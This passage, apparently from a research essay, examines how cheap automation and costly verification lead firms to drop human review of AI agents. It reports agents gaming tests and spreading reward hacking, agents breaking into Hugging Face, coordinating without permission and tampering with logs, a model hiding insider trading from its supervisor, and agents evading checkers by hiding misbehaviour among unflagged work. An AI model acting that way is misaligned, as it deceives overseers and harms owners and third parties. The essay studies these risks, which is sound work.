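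- cost to verify: *w* × *t*/*S*

*K* stands for computing power and accumulated knowledge, *w* for the reviewer's wage, *t* for the time before a mistake shows, and *S* for the reviewer's experience. Firms automate a task when automating it costs less than the wage, and they can afford to verify it when verifying it costs less than a set budget.

As *K* grows, the share of tasks that are cheap to automate rises towards 100%, but the share that people can afford to check does not rise, and it shrinks if reviewers lose experience. Hiring better reviewers may not help. For example, an expert who checks twice as fast but charges three times as much per hour raises the cost of each check by half.

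Catalini and colleagues define the "Measurability Gap" as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify. They acknowledge that it can understate how much automated work is too expensive to verify. If 60% of tasks are cheap to automate and 50% are affordable to verify, the gap is 10 percentage points. But if only 30% of tasks are both, the other 30% that are cheap to automate are too expensive to verify. These tasks fall in the "Runaway Risk Zone" and make up half of the work that firms would automate.

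The external cost in the model comes from work that is both unverified and misaligned:

*X* = (1 − τ)(1 − *s*)*L*,

where *L* is the amount of AI work, *s* is the verified share of it, and τ measures alignment from 0 to 1. With 1,000 units of AI work, 40% of it verified and τ at 0.9, *X* is 60 units. This output passes automated tests and counts as production until the fault appears, as with software that works well but contains a hidden security hole. Meanwhile it uses up resources that people could have consumed or invested.

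The model largely assumes the widening gap, because in its cost formulas computing power lowers the cost of automating and has no direct effect on the cost of verifying. Catalini and colleagues allow for monitoring tools that reveal mistakes sooner, which would enlarge the share of work that people can check. How fast the gap grows therefore depends on how fast such tools improve, which the model does not estimate. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), another theoretical paper, also argues that agents often make work cheaper to produce without making it equally cheap to defend. It predicts that the difference will shrink wherever checking is hard only because nobody has invested in the tools.

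Some work already avoids this problem. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how the AI found it, and Catalini and colleagues include proofs among the tasks whose structure makes them easier to verify than to understand fully.

Their account of alignment needs more caution. They assume that τ falls when the gap is positive and rises with the share of human time, *T*, that goes into steering and checking AI. For a constant gap *G*, it settles at

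τ = *T*/(*T* + η*G*),

where η sets how quickly alignment decays. If η is 1 and the gap is 0.4, spending a tenth of human time on oversight holds τ at 0.2, and spending half of it holds τ at about 0.56. These figures only illustrate the formula, since nobody has measured η. The decay itself is also doubtful for a model that no longer changes after its release. If nobody checks such a model, its faults persist, but it does not acquire new ones for that reason. Decay is more plausible when developers train new models on the unchecked output of old ones, which Catalini and colleagues also discuss.

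They add that reviewers help to automate their own work, because each correction a reviewer records can become training data. A diligent clerk therefore makes the shop's agent more reliable, which by Bastani and Cachon's result means the shop must pay more for the next clerk's diligence.

### Letting AI check AI

The shop could have a second AI, which needs no bonus, read every order. In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm uses whichever checker is cheaper, and the cost of AI checking falls towards zero as computing power grows. The saving may be smaller in practice, since *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* describes the latest AI judges as accurate but very expensive. It proposes contracts that adjust how much evaluation the buyer pays for. An AI checker can also skimp on checking, as Lijo's did when its prompt understated the error rate.

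A more serious limit is that the checker may have the same blind spots as the agent. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 errors and the shop runs two AI checkers, each of which misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, about 10 errors get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 100 do and the second checker adds nothing. Systems with similar designs and training data are more likely to make the same mistakes, and the shop may not notice, because an error that all its systems miss does not show up in its statistics until it causes damage.

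Catalini and colleagues therefore warn of false confidence, in which the share of work that firms count as verified rises while alignment gets worse. They model shared blind spots as a factor that multiplies the rate at which alignment decays, and they assume this factor is much larger than 1. It is plausible that shared blind spots speed up the decay, but the size of the factor is a guess and presumably depends on how different the two systems are.

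Relying heavily on a checker can also make its flaws matter more. If an agent drafts a thousand answers and submits the one the checker rates highest, that answer may be one the checker overrates. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) demonstrated such failures in a deliberately tiny system and repaired the checkers by scoring their verdicts against real outcomes, but it does not establish that the repair works for large models on open-ended tasks. The repair also has to wait for those outcomes. A program crashes within seconds, but an unsafe charger may take two years to catch fire. The repair is slowest for the tasks that people also find most expensive to verify.

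AI checking could still make human review affordable by flagging likely errors for people to check. Suppose the agent errs on 1% of 100,000 orders, and the checker flags 5,000 orders containing 800 of the 1,000 errors. Because 16% of the flagged orders are wrong, an accuracy bonus of $25 is enough to make the clerk check them. The shop pays the clerk about $115,000, and the clerk catches 400 errors. Using the same kind of bonus for every order would cost almost $40 million, and the clerk would catch 500. This resembles Wharton's advice to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

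No person sees the 200 errors in the unflagged orders. If the errors are accidents, the shop can estimate their cost by checking a random sample. But a misaligned agent might hide its worst actions among those orders. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, trading shares in a simulation, acted on inside information and hid the reason from its human supervisor, although nobody had told it to deceive. An agent that learned what the checker flags could keep such actions among the 95,000 unflagged orders, and if they were rare, a small random sample would probably miss them.

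## How much firms and people have handed over so far

Firms have a reason to drop human review wherever it costs them more than it saves, but the models that support this conclusion do not measure how many firms have dropped it. The available figures are easy to misread because a firm can use AI, and even replace workers with it, without delegating any decisions to it.

The share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, according to the OECD. Such figures presumably count a firm that drafts its emails with AI the same as one whose AI agents place orders. Software developers are far ahead of the average. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by the programmers' website Stack Overflow in which more than 70% of developers reported using AI every day.

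### Jobs cut and jobs never advertised

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the cuts as a sign that firms are already racing to automate. They also cite Salesforce, a business-software company that replaced 4,000 customer-support agents with AI.

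Employers have reason to credit AI for job cuts, since it lets them present the cuts to investors as progress rather than admit a mistake by blaming overhiring or weak sales. Dorsey's statement therefore does not establish that AI was the real reason, and it does not show which decisions, if any, AI now makes at Block. The Salesforce case is easier to believe because the AI took over an identifiable job. It is also better evidence of delegation, because Salesforce would have saved far less labour if staff had to approve each of the AI's replies.

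More often, firms seem to shrink by not hiring. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is a vendor study based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use the firm's model Claude. Two-thirds of these companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because their position was eliminated (Neely, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, 2026). Ten were hiring more, mainly to roll out the tools. The researchers chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere (Faisal, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, 2026).

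One of the 58 companies deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules, and then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. This required no layoffs, so it would not appear in any count of them, but people will now do far less of the checking than the company had planned.

### Code review at one company

The most detailed measurements of a firm reducing human review come from He and colleagues, who followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product.

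The company roughly reached the target after ten months, when the average developer's monthly output had risen from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3. He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after they took up AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. By that measure, AI raised output to about 1.5 times its previous level. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and it is unclear from the data how much of it came from AI.

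The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests the company produced at the start, about 11 had no human review. By the end, it produced 310 in the same length of time, and about 99 had none. People therefore reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number they did not review grew about ninefold.

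The share of pull requests on which a reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code carefully or not at all. Even a pull request without a reviewer has a human author, who may have read the AI's code before submitting it. Late in the study, the company began to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which is closer to full delegation.

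The company had little visible reason to stop. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and neither AI-written changes nor others seemed to need more repairs soon after merging. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it does not rule out security holes or hard-to-maintain code, which may take years to appear. A firm that counts only the errors it can see might therefore drop reviews that were worth keeping.

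Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity far more than it raised software releases. One plausible reason is that people still have to test the code and decide what to release. If so, firms will face the same pressure to delegate those steps to AI as they do with code review.

Anthropic's study of its own workforce shows signs of this pressure. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the same study that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person. This figure probably exaggerates the cost of human approval,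 since an idle agent costs much less than an idle employee.

Anthropic also sells these agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), outside researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing, shortly before the company's expected stock-market listing.

### Who decides when people use Claude

Anthropic also publishes data on how much of a task its users hand over. It distinguishes augmentation, in which a person and Claude work together, from automation, in which Claude completes a task with little or no input. In the study that Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) covered, augmentation made up 52% of use on the Claude website, down from 57% a year earlier. Its share then rose slightly by February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported in March. Businesses that build Claude into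 their own software automate more. Claims Journal (2025) put the automated share of their use at 77%, often including "full task delegation".

These shares do not show a steady move towards automation. They also do not measure delegation, because when a company's software sends a request to Claude, Anthropic's data cannot show whether an employee approves the result before it takes effect.

The shares also don't reflect changes in which products people use. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) rated Claude's autonomy in each conversation on a scale from 1 to 5. Autonomy was on average 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in its chat and office products. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when doing the same kind of work. The median session that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in the chat and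 office products, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Delegation can therefore grow as users move to agents, even if they use each product the same way as before.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average. It took about twelve per prompt for experts and five for novices, so lack of knowledge is not the only reason people delegate.

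Misaligned agents can still do harm when people choose their goals. The vending-machine agent fabricated supplier bids while pursuing the profit it was supposed to make, and a coding agent could do similar damage through the commands it chooses. The figures probably also understate delegation, because Anthropic left out sessions that run without a person taking part, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. The percentages also depend on how accurately a model classified who decided what from the transcripts.

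### Handing over personal decisions

For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. They defined a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions conflict with their values. They looked for conversations that could have any of these effects.

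The effect on actions is the closest to delegation. In one pattern, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, received the exact wording and instructions on when to send it, and appeared to send the messages unchanged. Some conversations had more than a hundred exchanges. A few users later regretted sending messages drafted by AI, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, since they could seldom see what users went on to believe or do. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they could have missed dependence that built up over months.

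People may delegate a lot even if the rate of disempowerment in this sense is low. By the researchers' definition, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation has lost a skill without being disempowered. Someone who let an agent handle all their shopping and got what they wanted would not be disempowered either.

In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, the share with a moderate or severe risk appeared to grow between late 2024 and late 2025. This trend is uncertain because the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also rated the conversations with these risks more favorably than average. A company that trains its AI to win approval may therefore encourage people to hand over decisions they would later want back. This commercial pressure does not depend on the cost of human review.

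### Whether competition is the cause

There is fairly good evidence that firms hand over work to save money and time, but little evidence that rivals force them to do so. He and colleagues mention that Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of its staff, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. An employee quoted in Anthropic's study of its workforce described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Competition may well explain these demands, but managers at a company with no rivals might make them too, because it would also like to produce more with fewer people.

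In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms automate more when they have more competitors. Comparing human review in industries with many competitors and in those with few would help test this prediction. The study by He and colleagues covered only one company, and the 58 companies in Anthropic's interviews were all Anthropic customers, so neither study allows this comparison.

Investors may be another cause. ServiceNow's finance chief told them in October 2026 that efficiency gains meant "we're able to not hire as many people", according to Neely. Fashion may also play a part, because executives set targets based on gains that industry leaders promise in public, while He and colleagues describe the credible evidence as far more modest. Some firms may want to avoid trouble with their staff. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research by Li and colleagues, which found that firms under scrutiny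 over labour issues invest in AI automation but not in other information technology.

About a third of the reductions in hiring described in Anthropic's interviews came from companies that left posts empty after people resigned, and the companies attributed the reductions to AI, not to a lack of candidates. Labour shortages could also push firms towards AI, but they do not explain these reductions well.

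Workers may also delegate because it benefits them. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and found that those who used it in the most automated way were the most optimistic about their future pay and job prospects. However, the survey excluded infrequent users, and AI enthusiasts may delegate more. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output barely changed after the order to double it. Each developer's output rose when they began using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

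## How delegation raises the damage misaligned agents can do

Suppose that the shop's agent has a flaw. In one decision out of 1,000, it puts a good customer review ahead of the shop's money. At first it makes 1,000 decisions a month with $20 at stake in each, and a clerk checks them all and catches 60% of the bad ones. A few years later it makes 10,000 decisions a month with $2,000 at stake in each, and the clerk checks only a tenth of them. If a bad decision costs the full amount, the expected monthly loss is:

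- at first: 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.4 × $20 = $8
- later: 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.94 × $2,000 = $18,800

The same flaw now causes a loss 2,350 times as large. Wider access multiplied the loss by 100, more decisions by 10 and less review by 2.35. An agent that went wrong a tenth as often would still cost the shop $1,880 a month. Even so, the shop saves money by dropping 9,000 reviews a month, because they would cost $45,000 at $5 each and prevent only $10,800 of the loss.

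The example treats a misaligned agent like a careless one, which probably understates how much access matters. A careless agent is as likely to spoil a small order as a large one, whereas a misaligned agent may act where doing so most advances its own goal. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), the potential harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes of its task. Firms that drop human review also depend more on automated monitoring. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening.

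### Many copies of one model

Agents that all fail at once are more dangerous than agents that fail one at a time, even if the expected loss is the same. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of misbehaving on any given day.

Suppose an owner runs 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance of misbehaving on any given day. If they fail independently, an average of one misbehaves per day. None misbehave on about 37% of days, and ten or more do on only about one day in ten million. If they all respond to the same trigger, there is a 0.1% chance each day that all 1,000 misbehave together, which still averages one incident per day. At $2,000 per incident, the owner could budget for the independent failures, but the shared trigger would cost $2 million in a day.

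A shared trigger is also harder to discover. An owner whose agents fail independently will probably see an incident within a few days and can look for the cause. With a shared trigger, there is a 69% chance that a year passes without an incident, and the owner may take this as proof that the agents are safe. Testing 1,000 copies under the same conditions reveals little more than testing one.

The trigger could be a faulty update, an unusual market price or a message that every agent reads. Real agents presumably fall between the two extremes, since copies of one model may receive different instructions and data.

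### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also fail together because they copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade code written to fool the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

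Most experiments used one OpenAI model, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read a record of each other's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A firm that tested such agents only one at a time would therefore badly underestimate how often they cheat in a team.

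The record marked a submission as accepted when it passed an automatic check, the sort of check a firm might use in place of a human reviewer. Dropping human review may therefore make agents misbehave more often, as well as letting more misbehaviour through. Vaid found that telling agents about the acceptance rule was enough to make some of them cheat. Among agents that worked alone and had no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 cheated in a comparison group of agents that worked in teams, had an empty record and had not read that rule.

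Correcting the record afterwards helped only partly. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw these cheats in the record cheated too. A shop in this position would need to hide bad work from its agents as well as reject it, although Vaid did not test whether hiding it works.

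Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the share at 12%. In the smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record had not yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already marked it as accepted.

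Seeing an accepted cheat raised cheating on a new problem from 32% to 70% within the same conversation, but the difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and cheating on such a test is very different from seeking power.

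### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI went further and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills on ExploitGym. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate test environments communicated without permission between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they found a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

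About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents clearly did not fail independently. But about 500 stayed out of the attack, and at least one declined to take part because it judged the plan malicious.

OpenAI initially reported that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Either way, a narrow goal was enough to make hundreds of agents seek access to another company's systems, which is power-seeking of the kind that instrumental convergence predicts.

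The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so part of the record was unreliable. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

The incident happened during a laboratory test, not in commercial work, so it is weak evidence that cost-cutting leads firms to put dangerous agents in charge. It is more relevant to takeovers that start inside a laboratory. For ordinary firms, it shows that agents that are nominally separate may still act together.

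### Why firms would deploy flawed agents

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes seriously the objection that firms would avoid agents that behave like this. If engineers could not build reliable planes, people would stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes. A robot cleaner that killed cats would not sell. Firms also pay heavily for unsafe products. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly.

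Carlsmith replies that these examples involve flaws buyers can see. The agents to worry about are useful and behave well in tests, but seek power in situations the tests did not cover. Their usefulness makes them hard to resist. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and will design vaccines or business strategies in return for food. The chimpanzees would seize power if that got them more food. Many people would use them anyway, and anyone who refused would fall behind.

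A firm might deploy a flawed agent because its managers do not know about the flaw. An agent that pursued deployment as a means to its own goal would have reason to hide the flaw. But Carlsmith expects some firms to deploy an agent even if they know or strongly suspect that it is flawed. The profits may come long before any failure, the managers may think they can contain the failure, and most of the harm may fall on other people. Each deployment may also add so little to the total risk that stopping it would seem pointless.

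The risk also grows with the number of firms, because one misjudgement may be enough to cause the damage. If 50 firms each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous agent is safe, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one deploys it is 92%.

Carlsmith does not treat this outcome as inevitable. Drug companies also gain by being first to market, yet regulation, liability and market pressure have prevented a race to the bottom on safety. He put rough probabilities on six premises about what would happen by 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

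| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in use are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
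| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Together these probabilities imply about a 5% chance of catastrophe. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised this estimate to more than 10%. The original probabilities for the first four premises imply a 13.5% chance that deployed agents cause trillion-dollar damage by seeking power. Agents that plan and use tools have since become common, so the first premise looks much more likely to be true than it did in 2021. Treating it as certain and leaving the other probabilities unchanged would raise the chance of such damage to about 21% and the chance of catastrophe to about 8%.

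All of these numbers are uncertain. Carlsmith's total ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* notes that estimates from reviewers who used his framework differed by a factor of about a million. His estimates for the individual premises are more useful than the total. He was fairly confident that the incentives to delegate would be strong, but far less confident that safe agents would be much harder to build than flawed ones. If safe agents turn out to be nearly as cheap and capable, those incentives would do much less harm.

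### Whether prices keep agents at work

Prices may restrain a misaligned agent even when no person checks it. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter models how this works and when it fails. The agent puts an amount *a* of its firm's AI capacity into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to its unauthorised task, which might be passing performance tests without delivering what the owner wants. If it diverts anything, it does so until

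*m*(*X*) × Π<sub>a</sub> = ψ/(*b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*).

On the left, Π<sub>a</sub> is the profit from one more unit of useful capacity, and *m*(*X*) is the share of income that firms expect to keep when total diversion is *X*. The right side is what the same unit would add to the agent's score if diverted. The parameter ψ sets how much the agent values its score, and *b*<sub>0</sub> sets how quickly the reward for further diversion falls. The agent stops diverting capacity when diverting one more unit would lower expected profit by as much as it would add to the score.

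Prices affect Π<sub>a</sub>. When agents divert more, firms have a smaller amount of useful AI for their staff to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour and scarcer useful AI make the next unit of useful work more profitable, so agents shift back towards it.

Diversion also lowers *m*(*X*) because it makes the economy-wide loss more likely. That loss does not reduce the agent's score, so the agent has less reason to do useful work.

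In Pinter's example, the shared loss destroys 99% of output, and three levels of diversion satisfy the condition. The table shows both forces at those levels, with values derived from the model's equations.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of shared loss | Income firms expect to keep | Profit from one more useful unit | Same profit after allowing for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 0.205 | 0.177 |
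| 35% | 83% | 18% | 0.284 | 0.051 |
| 87% | 99% | 2.3% | 1.05 | 0.024 |

From the top row to the bottom, prices make useful work about five times as profitable, but the share of income that firms expect to keep falls almost fortyfold. The shared risk therefore outweighs the restraint that prices place on diversion. The middle outcome is unstable because agents that expect slightly more than 35% diversion respond by diverting even more. So two outcomes can last, one with little diversion and one with a great deal. If agents valued their score about 18% more than in this example, only the high-diversion outcome would remain.

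In the model with one industry, firms install too much AI capacity as long as the feedback from the shared risk is not too strong, so people would be better off if all firms cut capacity slightly. Owners ignore their effect on the chance of a loss. They also overlook that wages rise when all firms expand, which weakens the discipline of prices, and that the added risk encourages agents to divert more. In the example where firms install about 16% too much, the last unit of capacity lowers human welfare by 0.200 and raises it by only 0.141.

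With two industries, the result can reverse. In Pinter's example, agents in one industry divert 61% of their capacity and agents in the other divert 0.25%. Adding a unit of capacity to the first industry raises total diversion by 0.634 units, but adding one to the second lowers it by 0.021 units because this draws the first industry's agents back to useful work. A small charge on capacity therefore makes people better off if it applies to the first industry alone or equally to both, but worse off if it applies only to the second. The reversal disappears if customers can easily replace one product with the other.

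The agents in these examples are too small to affect wages or risk. Pinter also considers a single controller that directs the agents of many firms, which is closer to the case of many copies acting as one. This controller gains from diversion because lower demand for labour cuts its firms' wage bill, but it also takes into account that diversion endangers the income of all its firms. Central control can therefore increase or reduce diversion. Many copies of one model are most dangerous when they respond to the same trigger without weighing the joint result.

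Pinter obtained twelve sets of parameter values from AI models, three under each of four model names, but could not verify the exact versions. The central values imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and that the chance of a shared loss is between 0.1% and 1.3% a year. But most of the models directly provided a figure for how much capacity agents would divert without shared risk, so the low figures largely repeat the models' assumptions. In two of the models' more pessimistic scenarios, the chance of a shared loss is about 68% and 83%.

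### Whether visible failures make firms delegate less

Firms can learn from failures. If the shop finds that its agent goes wrong five times as often as it thought, human review may be worth its cost again and the clerk may return. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a similar response at the institute. After agents in one of its cybersecurity tests acted against real people, which was not part of their task, AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began to monitor the tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By October it was able to resume most of its testing.

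After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI also planned better controls, which its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups under security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. These controls may well make each delegated task safer. They may also give a firm the confidence to delegate more tasks, in which case the total risk could fall or rise.

A firm is most likely to become more cautious after a failure if it bears the loss itself. The agents that OpenAI was testing harmed another company, so OpenAI's own loss depends partly on the courts. California is suing it over the incident. A firm also has to notice a failure before it can respond. The refund agent's rising review scores hid the fact that it was giving away money, and agents that share a rare trigger may all fail at once, with no earlier failure to warn the firm. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across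 the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the causes of the worst.

Carlsmith gives further reasons to doubt that early failures, or "warning shots", will be enough. Developers may recognise a problem without solving it, and some fixes only hide it. For example, a system penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that developers would detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will notice. If visible failures become rarer, agents may have become safer or just better at avoiding detection, and a firm could easily mistake one for the other. Finally, even if most firms become cautious, a few may carry on and put the others under pressure to follow.

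Any retreat may also be temporary. In a multi-period version of Pinter's model, a shared loss destroys 20% of income, so firms can afford less AI capacity in the next period. Useful capacity becomes scarcer, agents divert less of it, and the chance of another loss falls from 4.9% to 3.0%. The risk falls because firms have less AI, not because they have learned anything about their agents, so diversion and risk rise again as firms rebuild capacity.

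## Losing the staff who could notice or undo AI errors

A firm can delegate less after a failure only if people notice the failure and can still do the work. Once the shop stops the reviews, nobody sees a bad order go out. A clerk who has only approved orders for years may no longer know how to choose a supplier unaided. And if the shop decides to hire buyers again, the old ones may have retired with nobody trained to replace them.

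Each of these losses makes a misaligned agent harder to stop. An agent that nobody watches can pursue its own goal for longer. If the clerk cannot do the work, the owner will hesitate to switch the agent off even with good evidence against it, and if there are no buyers to hire, switching it off may mean closing the shop. An agent that does exactly what the owner wants creates the same dependence, so if the AI company doubles its fee, the owner has to pay.

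Suppose the shop earns $10,000 a day, and investigating the agent means switching it off for ten days. If the staff can handle 80% of the business without it, the pause costs $20,000. If they can handle none, it costs $100,000. If the suspected fault would cost $400,000, the owner should investigate once the chance of a fault reaches 5% in the first case, but 25% in the second. The loss of skill therefore makes the owner less likely to investigate a faulty agent, even if the agent does nothing to resist.

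People can also miss errors in work they are checking. *The Institutional Window* cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which inexperienced mammogram readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI suggested a wrong rating. Paying reviewers to stay alert would not help much if they lack the skill to tell when the AI is wrong.

### Doctors and pilots who work with automation

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it for some examinations but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma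 or cancer in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients differed somewhat between the two periods and that it is unclear whether those examined without AI were chosen at random. The study also did not record how long doctors spent looking. The journal later published a correction restoring a missing variable, the reason for each colonoscopy. *The Institutional Window* cites a commentary noting that the number of procedures nearly doubled during the study. Busier doctors might have found fewer adenomas with or without AI.

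Other doctors disputed what the fall means. In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with AI may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need without AI. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

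A larger trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The rate at which experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The trial could have missed a moderate loss, since its margin of error allows for a fall to about 23%.

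The two results are compatible because the Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. Even a temporary loss matters for safety, because a doctor has to take over as soon as the AI fails, without months of practice first. The evidence remains thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this kind of skill loss only in the Polish study.

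Aviation has had this problem for longer. Budzyń and his colleagues cite research on airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) as evidence that excessive automation has weakened manual flying skills. Some skills fade faster than others. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fits a model of forgetting to data from four fields, and the fitted rates differ by a factor of about 25. Flying skills fade slowly, while students who had used GPT-4 freely in four 90-minute sessions scored 17% lower on an exam without it. Each rate was chosen to reproduce the decline in that field, so the good fit is only weak evidence that the model is right.

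### How much practice keeps a skill alive

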